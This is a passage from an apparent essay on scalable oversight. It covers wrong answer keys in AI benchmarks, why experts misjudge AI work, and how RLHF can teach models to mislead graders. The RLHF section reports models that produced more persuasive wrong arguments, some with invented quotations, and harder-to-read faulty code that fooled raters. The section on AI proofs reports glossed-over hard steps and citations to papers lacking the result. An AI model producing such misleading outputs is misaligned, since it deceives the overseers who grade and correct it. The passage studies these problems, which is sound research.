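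Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The teams revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 uncertain, because settling them would have required outside authorities, unusual assumptions or knowledge the reviewers lacked. An uncertain question may be sound, and more than half of the defect types that Zhai and colleagues recorded concern the author's explanation, which a scorer never uses. The share of questions revised or marked uncertain, 73%, is therefore not the share of answers that were wrong.

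The change in scores gives a better idea of how many answers were affected. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up between a sixth and a third of the benchmark. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the 18% to 29% found in biology and chemistry.

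*The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 mathematics problems that Zhai and colleagues had already passed or revised. Three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics rejected 18 of them, or 9%. Some of the 18 may have been sound but unsuited to the new study, which also needed a short statement of each solution's key idea. So the reviewers probably found errors in at most 9% of the sample, though they may have missed others.

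### Why a filter for hard questions keeps the wrong answers

FutureHouse blamed much of the error rate on the rule that models had to fail each question. The rule pushed authors towards trick questions, such as one asking for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid. The rule would have raised the error rate even if every author had written in good faith, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

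Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong, an error rate of 5%. The models solve 90% of the 950 questions with correct answers and fail the other 95. They also appear to fail all 50 questions with wrong answers. The filter keeps these 145 questions, and 50 of them, about 34%, have wrong answers.

In general, let $e$ be the share of wrong keys before filtering and $a$ the share of sound questions that the models solve. If the models never happen to match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions that remain is

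$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

With $e = 0.05$, the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass the filter is 10% when the models solve half of the sound questions, 34% when they solve 90% and 84% when they solve 99%. The better the models are, the more the filter selects for wrong keys. A review that catches half of them would reduce the 34% to 21%, still about four times the original 5%.

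The published figures for HLE allow a rough estimate of how often question writers would have to make mistakes to produce the reported error rates. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the screening against AI models. If each attempt was a separate question and every wrong answer key passed, wrong keys in just 5.4% of attempts would produce FutureHouse's 29% error rate among the questions that passed, and 3.3% would produce the organisers' 18%. In reality, many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, and later reviews removed some mistakes. Revision makes the problem worse, though, because writers have to change questions that the models can solve, while a question with a wrong key passes on the first try.

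The filter therefore explains how competent people could produce such a poor answer key. It also makes HLE's error rate weak evidence of how often experts are wrong in their ordinary work.

The same selection happens without any filter when researchers use a benchmark for years. As models improve, they solve more of the sound questions, so a growing share of the questions they still fail are flawed. If scores then stop rising, errors in the answer key may be the reason.

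### Sorting a model's failures in physics

Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, investigated whether this had happened in physics. Leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks, yet physicists who worked with them found them very capable. The team chose three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) and three for which experts had written new questions: the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (most areas of physics research).

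On four of the benchmarks, doctoral students in physics reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE and PHYBench, and one attempt in the other two. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, regardless of the model's answer, and repaired the faulty ones where they could.

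| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE, physics | 98 failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
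| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

The reviewers sorted 308 errors into 194 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors. The scores are GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over several attempts, before and after the corrections.

In physics, defective questions account for 63% of the errors, not 63% of all questions. On four benchmarks, reviewers checked only the questions the model had failed, and by the formula above, defective questions are concentrated among those. Nobody reviewed the 252 questions, out of 502, that the model passed on those benchmarks.

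If the reviewers were right, at least 86 of the 202 HLE physics questions (43%) are defective, as are at least 13%, 26% and 18% of the questions sampled from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The true figures could be higher, since a model can pass a defective question by guessing what its author meant or by making the same mistake as the author. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the counts give the actual defect rates among the questions reviewed, 60% and 38%. Many of these faults were missing assumptions rather than wrong physics, and the specialists repaired all but one of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark.

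The higher scores also call for caution. On the first four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues removed only defective questions that the model had failed in the audit run. Removing failures raises a score even if the model's answers don't improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's 47.3% on HLE physics corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202, and the same number out of the 116 remaining questions would be 82%. It scored 78.7% when the researchers ran it again. Dropping defective questions is fair, but a fair audit would also drop the ones the model passed.

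CMT-Benchmark offers a cleaner comparison because 49 of its 50 questions were kept and the same grading method was used before and after the repairs. The model's score on it rose by 26 points. CritPt had the largest rise of the expert-written benchmarks, but repaired questions account for little of it. Its official answers are not public, so the specialists worked out their own. Graded against the specialists' answers, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 original questions before any repairs. The earlier score of 32.3% came from a different evaluator, Artificial Analysis, which had used all 70 questions and the official answers.

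The expert reviewers could also be wrong. Two of them independently labelled 196 of the failed questions and disagreed on 56 (29%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those cases, they agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only on whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22 (11% of the 196), they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

A shared mistake would not appear in that figure. The doctoral students saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, so automation bias may have made them too lenient. A single specialist handled each problem on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt and could use AI. If a model led a specialist to a wrong answer, that answer became the new key, and similar models would score a point for repeating it. Ansari and colleagues tried to limit this risk by asking specialists to outline their own approach before reading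 the official solution and to verify their results independently.

### Models that find the experts' mistakes

A model's disagreement with the answer key can also help locate errors in the key. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The financial news site Value The Markets reports in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* that 7% to 10% of the problems were originally estimated to contain errors.

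In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags were correct. After a human review, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together these are 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, which is at least four times an earlier estimate of the error rate.

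The most likely reason for the gap is that a solution is much easier to check badly than to check well. A mathematician who reads an argument may accept a faulty step that she would have caught by solving the problem from scratch. Few reviewers can take days over one problem, whereas models can attempt every problem many times. Some of the errors in the 42% may also be less serious than the fatal ones in the first announcement.

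Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, which the old key had hidden. The order of the models stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found wrong answer keys even though it did not filter out problems that AI could solve. Its 50 problems are unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day. Contributors most often adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers, so few people could have been better qualified to write the answer.

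At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several of these problems. Chandra and colleagues took the cases back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, and the remaining failure was on a problem that involves some play on its wording. If the team had trusted the original answer key, it would have reported a lower score and perhaps looked for a weakness that the model did not have.

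An automated analysis later found two more problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. For these, the team accepted each of the conventions the models had chosen.

These corrections are more convincing than a physicist's general impression that the model's answer looks better, because a contributor can point to the line where a calculation went wrong, and people often misjudge work they can't check this way. But only disagreements prompted a second look, so if Astra and a contributor made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

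### What wrong keys do to a comparison of methods

An alignment researcher usually wants to know which of two methods works better, and a flawed key may still be good enough for that. As in the clinic's yes-or-no test, random errors in the key narrow the gap between two methods, partly because a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong key. If the key is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions, a true lead of $d$ shrinks on average to

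$$d(1-2e).$$

At $e = 0.2$, a true lead of ten points shrinks to six. The clinic would need about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many questions to distinguish six points from chance as reliably as ten, and expert-written questions are expensive.

More options weaken the effect, because two wrong answers are less likely to match. With $k$ options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the lead shrinks from $d$ to $d\left(1 - \frac{k}{k-1}e\right)$. For $e = 0.2$, a 10-point lead shrinks to 7.3 points with four options, and to nearly 8 with open-ended answers, where a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key.

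On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points before the audit to 33 after it, a change in the expected direction. The formula cannot account for the exact numbers because the questions and grading changed along with the answer key.

Random errors in an answer key also limit the score that a perfect method can get. If 20% of the key's answers are wrong, a method that answers every question correctly scores 80%. A method that scores 95% must be matching many of the wrong answers, perhaps because it has memorised the key or learned to imitate the reasoning of the people who wrote it.

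Experts' mistakes are often not random, and then the better method can lose, as adviser B lost to adviser A. In a two-option test, let $\Delta_r$ be one method's advantage over another on questions where the key is right, and $\Delta_w$ its advantage where the key is wrong. Then

$$\text{true lead} = (1-e)\Delta_r + e\Delta_w, \qquad \text{measured lead} = (1-e)\Delta_r - e\Delta_w.$$

A method loses points on the test whenever it improves on the experts' answers. Even if only 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a method that is 40 points more accurate than another on those questions will score lower overall unless it is also at least 2.1 points more accurate on the rest. With open-ended answers, a method that corrects the experts gets no credit rather than losing points, but it still scores lower on those questions than any method that repeats their mistake.

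In the audits, correcting FrontierMath and CMT-Benchmark left the order of models broadly unchanged. On CMT-Benchmark, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these audits compared general-purpose models, which differ mainly in ability. Alignment methods may differ in how closely they teach a model to follow expert opinion, and when they do, an answer key written by experts can reverse their ranking. None of the audits compared methods that differ in this way.

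The ranking on PHYBench did change, and the change shows how an audit can introduce its own bias. Before the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest score of the three models, at 26.5% against 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Afterwards it had the highest, at 90.2% against 89.9%. Most of the change must come from the marking software, which had rejected 40 correct answers. But Ansari and colleagues chose which questions to review from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. They removed 13 defective questions that this model had failed and kept any that only the other models had failed, which favours GPT-5.6 Sol. The final gap is only 0.3 points, so this could be enough to decide first place.

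The clinic would make the same mistake if it asked its doctors to recheck only the questions on which adviser B disagreed with the key. Corrections could then raise B's score but never lower it. To compare A and B fairly, the doctors should recheck every question that either adviser appeared to get wrong, without knowing which adviser gave which answer. They should also recheck a random sample of the questions that both appeared to get right, because checking only disagreements would miss any mistake that both advisers share with the key.

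## Why experts misjudge the work they are shown

No answer key can cover every acceptable proof, treatment plan or research report, so experts have to read and grade each output. They often work fast and rely partly on intuition. How far to trust their grades depends on how they acquired that intuition.

### When an expert's intuition is worth trusting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, while Klein had studied cases in which intuition succeeded, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse.

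Both regard skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern she has met before, often without her noticing. This works only if the field has stable regularities, so that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

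Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, players soon learn whether a plan worked, and a master builds up an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns. Weaker grandmasters can also recognise the strength of a brilliant move they would never have found, if someone leads them through it. This is encouraging for grading, because it means an expert can sometimes judge work that is better than her own, as long as she sees the steps.

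Medicine partly meets the conditions. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect dangerous infections before blood tests come back positive, because they have seen many sick infants and learned what happened to them. But feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

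Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that both the professionals and outside observers have trouble telling which. A doctor who treats patients well may be worse at grading an AI's advice about patients she will never meet, because she doesn't find out whether her grades were right.

Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of these forecasts, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so no amount of practice would help.

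A researcher debugging an alignment experiment gets quick feedback, because the code either runs or fails, but a reviewer who decides that a model is safe to deploy may wait years to learn whether she was right. A survey of professions that Kahneman and Klein cite also found that expertise develops more easily when the thing being judged stays the same. Developers replace their models every few months, so signs of honesty that a reviewer learned from one model may mean little in the next. Given the slow feedback and changing models, her hunch that a model is aligned deserves little trust, though she can still do well on the parts she can check by calculation or experiment.

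### Disagreement, inconsistency and shared bias

Graders go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. Experts disagree with one another, a single expert gives different grades on different days, and all of them can make the same mistake. The earlier model of rating error can separate these. Let expert $i$ grade an output of true merit $t$ on occasion $k$:

$$x_{ik} = t + b + u_i + v_{ik}.$$

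Here $b$ is again the shared bias, $u_i$ is this expert's own lasting reaction to the output, with variance $\tau^2$, and $v_{ik}$ is the variation from one day to the next, with variance $\omega^2$. If $n$ experts each grade the output $m$ times, and these errors are independent with mean zero, the average grade has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{nm}.$$

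If $b = 1$, $\tau^2 = 3$ and $\omega^2 = 1$, one expert grading once has an expected squared error of 5. Asking her to grade the same output four times only reduces it to 4.25, whereas asking four experts once each reduces it to 2. Adding more experts cannot reduce it below 1, because they share the same bias.

Agreement between HealthBench's physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and an AI grader agreed with the physicians about as often, according to figures that Borgohain and Mariathas cite from its developers. By Borgohain and Mariathas's own count, graders were unanimous on 77.5% of cases, so the lower range must rest on a different measure. Chance could account for much of even the 77.5%, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

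Part of this disagreement came from poorly specified cases. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the patient's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear, but when they don't know the patient's age or other medicines, they may each assume something different. Supplying the missing facts would probably reduce disagreement, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

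No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so we cannot tell from the data how consistent each one was. In a study of breast biopsies cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who reviewed the same case of atypia, a borderline abnormality, a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Another study found 48% agreement between different pathologists on such cases. If the two figures are comparable, much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists comes from individual inconsistency.

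Kahneman and Klein describe an older experiment that shows how inconsistency makes experts less accurate. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no extra information, but it applied the clinician's own rules the same way every time.

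Bias that experts share is harder to find because it doesn't make them disagree. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various studies. They answered by intuition, without applying rules they certainly knew, and chose poorly. If they had sat on a panel reviewing an experiment with too few cases, they might have approved it unanimously.

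### Refereeing proofs by AI

Even mathematicians, who should be among the best graders because a proof's validity doesn't depend on taste, can struggle to check AI solutions. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not yet published. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

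Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists for *First Proof Second Batch*, three for each of ten problems. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees graded each one without knowing which system had written it. The referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. They counted an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to correct it without review.

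The editors finally judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions and 3 in need of major revisions, and they rejected 19. Referees sometimes differed by one grade. One referee judged a solution to the first problem flawless, while the other thought it needed minor revisions. The referees of another solution debated whether a large gap called for major revisions or rejection. Neither dispute affected whether the solution passed. But some answers were so close to the pass boundary that Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

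The AI systems' writing style made their errors hard to spot. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often proved the routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest step, saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. At the decisive step of one proof about a random process, the system cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that it can fail on a set of probability zero. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error. In another proof, the referees spent a long time on a supposed fact from the literature and concluded that it was probably true, but found that nobody had proved it.

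A referee used to human authors may assume that a proof that is careful about small details is also careful about large ones, but in these proofs the first was not evidence of the second. Kahneman and Klein would expect this mistake when experts apply a skill learned on one task to another that only looks the same.

The second round shows how much the referees agreed, but it doesn't measure how often they accepted a wrong proof. The organisers could estimate that by including proofs with known errors and counting how many the referees accept.

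### What training on approval does to errors

The referees at First Proof graded finished systems. Developers also use people's grades to train models, which changes the kinds of errors the models make. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects ratings, trains a reward model to predict them, and adjusts the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An error lowers the main model's reward only if raters notice it.

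Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors, which raters catch 90% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which they catch half the time. Raters accept 26 of the 100. If training then removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them, 6 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones remain. The model now makes far fewer errors, but raters accept about 41% of them instead of 26%, because most of the remaining ones are subtle.

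Training can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making them less frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in two seven-billion-parameter models, far weaker than today's. One answered two-option questions about long passages from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how the raters checked code.

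In one study, 35 hired evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question, and 10 hired students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Each group graded outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after (%) |
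|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first setting, raters ended up choosing wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Raters shared this bias, with 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, making more errors after training than before.

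The last column counts only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training. On a two-option question, it chose the same wrong option both times and only the argument changed. The removal of obvious errors therefore cannot explain the increase. The new arguments were more consistent and used more persuasive quotations, some invented. The new programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote.

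When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled raters far less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models need not have intended to deceive anyone.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for careful expert graders. Three minutes is very little time for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the raters were already close to guessing before training, with an error rate above 40%. The reward for programs was also unusually crude. The result is best read as showing that ordinary training can cause the problem, and it is little help in estimating how large the problem is in current models.

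### How the worse method can win

Suppose a developer is comparing two training methods, A and B. Raters approve 90% of the correct outputs from either method. Method A produces correct outputs 80% of the time, and raters approve 10% of its errors. Method B produces correct outputs 70% of the time, but its errors are more persuasive, and raters approve 40% of them.

| | Correct and approved | Wrong and approved | Total approval | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
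|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 72% | 2% | 74% | 2.7% |
| Method B | 63% | 12% | 75% | 16% |

The developer picks B. A user who relies on the raters' approval will then meet about six times as many errors as with A.

In general, if a method is correct with probability $a$, and raters approve a share $s$ of correct outputs and $f$ of wrong ones, its approval rate is

$$as + (1-a)f.$$

Raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by $s - f$ points, which is 0.8 points for method A and 0.5 for method B. As errors become more persuasive, correcting them raises approval less, and it has no effect on approval when raters accept wrong outputs as often as right ones.

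Collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Combining several ratings of each output may help if the raters' mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three such raters still favours B, by 78.6% to 78.3%, but a vote of five favours A, by 79.5% to 78.9%. The developer could instead reject any output that at least one rater objects to. With this rule, two independent raters are enough to put A ahead, by 65.0% to 61.5%, though they now reject 19% of correct outputs. If the raters all miss the same errors, for example because they share a bias, none of these rules changes the ranking.

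### More time, structured review and AI critics

There is little evidence that giving graders more time improves their judgement. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. One of the reward models for the reading questions was trained on judgements made without a time limit, and the language model trained with it still became more misleading, though this may be because the reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people became more confident in wrong answers after twenty minutes of research. Time is most useful to a grader who knows how to find the error, such as a mathematician who can work through the doubtful step. The First Proof referees had two days together for a kind of review that normally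 takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

Structured review has better support, at least for reducing noise. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgement with fixed rules or formulas. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the rest. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency. A grader who checks a fixed list of points should gain some of that advantage, but if the list omits the error that matters, every grader who uses it will miss that error.

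In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, referees began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so that the quality of the writing wouldn't affect their judgement of whether a proof was valid. Correct proofs were sometimes badly written. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems but received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its answers.

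The round also introduced penalties for wrong proofs. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a blank or openly partial answer received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counted a solution as passed if its average score was at least 0.5, as First Proof did. The survey points out that the penalty makes the burden of reading bad proofs part of the test. Anthropic's system Siege submitted nothing on five problems and passed three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

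Penalties discourage guessing only if referees catch the errors. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1, a rejected one costs 1, and referees accept every correct proof and a share $f$ of wrong ones. A system that thinks its proof is correct with probability $p$ gains on average by submitting it whenever

$$p > \frac{1 - 2f}{2 - 2f}.$$

The threshold is 50% if referees are perfect, 44% if they accept 10% of wrong proofs, and 17% if they accept 40%. Persuasive errors therefore make the penalty less effective as well as the grades less reliable.

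Kahneman and Klein also recommend the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down reasons why. People think of more criticisms when they take the failure as certain. A grader could likewise assume that an AI's proof contains a serious error and look for it. Their evidence is about plans and decisions, so whether this helps with AI outputs remains to be tested, and it might lead graders to reject more correct work.

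AI-written critiques address the problem more directly, because an AI critic can read every line without tiring and point the expert to a specific step. Checking that step is much easier than searching a long solution for an unknown mistake. The best evidence for such critiques comes from Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, described earlier, in which AI flagged many serious errors that expert vetting had missed and a human review confirmed that faults were common.

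First Proof offers a less direct test. Several of its entrants were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more AI models repeatedly and have them check and revise each other's work before a human sees it. In the second round, the editors passed six solutions from ProofCouncil, which was built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and five from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, used the same model and also got five passes, at about forty times the cost. In the third round, solutions to nine problems passed for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, and only four for MerLean, another harness that used Astra. Checking by AI can therefore improve the work experts receive, but it doesn't do so reliably. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of criticism from that of extra computing and, in ProofCouncil's case, additional models.

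A critic can also mislead the expert. She may defer to it when it finds nothing wrong, which is a form of automation bias, and a critic built on the same model as the author may miss the same errors. In the example above, if a critic halves the share of errors that raters accept and leaves their approval of correct outputs unchanged, method A gets 73% approval and B gets 69%, so the better method scores higher. If the critic catches only A's obvious errors and none of B's persuasive ones, B's lead grows.

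Critics therefore need to be tested on errors that have already fooled people. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance for graders had not done this. They also found that a detector can do well on artificial cases and fail on natural ones. Their detector, which read a model's internal activity, was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF. If developers use a critic's help in training, the model will learn to make errors that both the critic and the expert miss, so even a critic that worked well before training has to be tested again on what the trained model produces.

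## When the task spans more fields than any expert knows

Even a careful grader with a good AI critic can judge only work she understands. *Domain overlap* is the share of the knowledge required for a task that the expert judging it has. Suppose the clinic's adviser writes a treatment plan for a patient with heart failure, diabetes and depression, and checking the plan takes ten judgements. A cardiologist who can make six of them has an overlap of 60%. If the plan contains one error, equally likely to fall under any of the ten judgements, she will find it at most 60% of the time, however long she looks.

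Real knowledge doesn't divide into equal parts like this, but *Measuring the match between evaluators and evaluees* (2016) uses journals to measure how closely the expertise of research evaluation panels matches that of the groups they judge. A close match can be hard to arrange, and the physics audit described earlier lacked experts for some problems. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's opinion piece on research funding, argues that reviewers are least likely to have deep knowledge of the most specialised proposals. Conflict-of-interest rules make this worse, because the people who know a narrow field best have often worked with the applicants.

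### Just outside the field

In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) showed 74 Swiss physicians short videos of an actor playing a patient with either one illness or two, such as diabetes and post-traumatic stress disorder. The physicians didn't know that the study was about telling one illness from two. Hausmann and colleagues measured their performance with $d'$, which is zero for someone who cannot tell the difference. General practitioners and psychiatrists did worse when one of the two illnesses was outside their field. Across all the physicians, $d'$ averaged 1.43 when both illnesses were within their field and 0.84 when one was physical and the other mental. An unbiased judge with these values would be right about 76% and 66% of the time.

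Most errors were missed second illnesses. Physicians confident enough to count as having made a diagnosis found only one illness in 71% of the patients who had two, but diagnosed two in only 7% of the patients who had one. Emergency residents did about equally well whether the two illnesses came from the same field or different fields, perhaps because they see more varied patients. The study used only eight videos, and the same-field pairs were different cases from the mixed pairs, so some of the gap between them may reflect how hard the cases were.

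Specialists also tend to attribute problems to their own field when the cause lies elsewhere. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (Hashem, Chi and Friedman, 2003), 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases. The physicians proposed more diagnoses from their own specialty than from outside it and gave the diagnoses from their own specialty higher probabilities.

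Other doctors give no answer at all. *Understanding the Diagnosis of Primary Headaches in Outpatients* followed 99 patients whom doctors outside neurology and related departments had referred to Japanese headache specialists. Of these, 59 arrived without a diagnosis and 36 with the one the specialists later gave, which leaves only about four with a wrong one. These figures exaggerate how often doctors are stuck, because doctors refer the patients who puzzle them, but they suggest that many doctors recognise when a case is beyond them.

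### What GPQA's validators knew

In 2023, David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In validating the questions, they measured how much expertise in the right field helps. After an expert wrote a question, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise it before a third expert tried. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted each question. They could search the web and earn large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent over 35 minutes per question on average.

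The experts were right 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing would score 25%, so if people either know an answer or guess, as in the earlier calculation for Bowman and colleagues' participants, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders only about 12%, even after half an hour of searching.

The experts' own mistakes matter just as much when experts serve as judges. In an undated post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's makers explains that 65% agreement means up to 35% of the questions could be flawed. In a quarter of the disagreements, though, the experts' comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other 26% are a mixture of bad questions and mistakes the experts didn't recognise, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The post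 adds that even experts in the same subfield can have knowledge that does not overlap. A matching job title is therefore weak evidence that an expert can judge a particular answer.

GPQA's most reliable questions are in a subset called Diamond. For each of its 198 questions, either both experts answered correctly or one did and the other made a clear mistake. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Diamond, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page no longer adds new models because scores have stopped distinguishing them. The 65% comes from the full set, so it isn't directly comparable. But a score of 96.3% implies that few of Diamond's answer keys are wrong, unless models have learned to predict the question writers' mistakes, as the post expects them to do eventually.

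### Asking specialists only what they can rule out

If experts know only part of what a task demands, an evaluator can ask each of them for less than a full answer. This already happens in medicine, though not by design. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* (Scott and Campbell, 2018) describes patients who are passed from one specialist to another, each saying that the problem lies in someone else's area. In an audit the paper cites, only 69 of 120 reply letters from specialists about diagnostic questions stated a specific diagnosis. This fails the patient, but a specialist who rules out their own area still provides some information about the answer.

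Suppose a patient's symptoms could come from the heart, the gut, the nerves or the hormones, and the clinic has one specialist for each. A model picks one of the four. Nobody at the clinic can say which is right, but the cardiologist may be able to rule out the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this kind of information to estimate a model's accuracy.

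For each case, the clinic picks a specialist at random and asks her only whether the option in her field is the right answer. If she says yes, the clinic has an ordinary label. If she says no, it has a *complementary label*, a judgement that one option is wrong. A quarter of the cases will reach the specialist whose option is right, so 400 cases should produce about 100 confirmations and 300 rejections.

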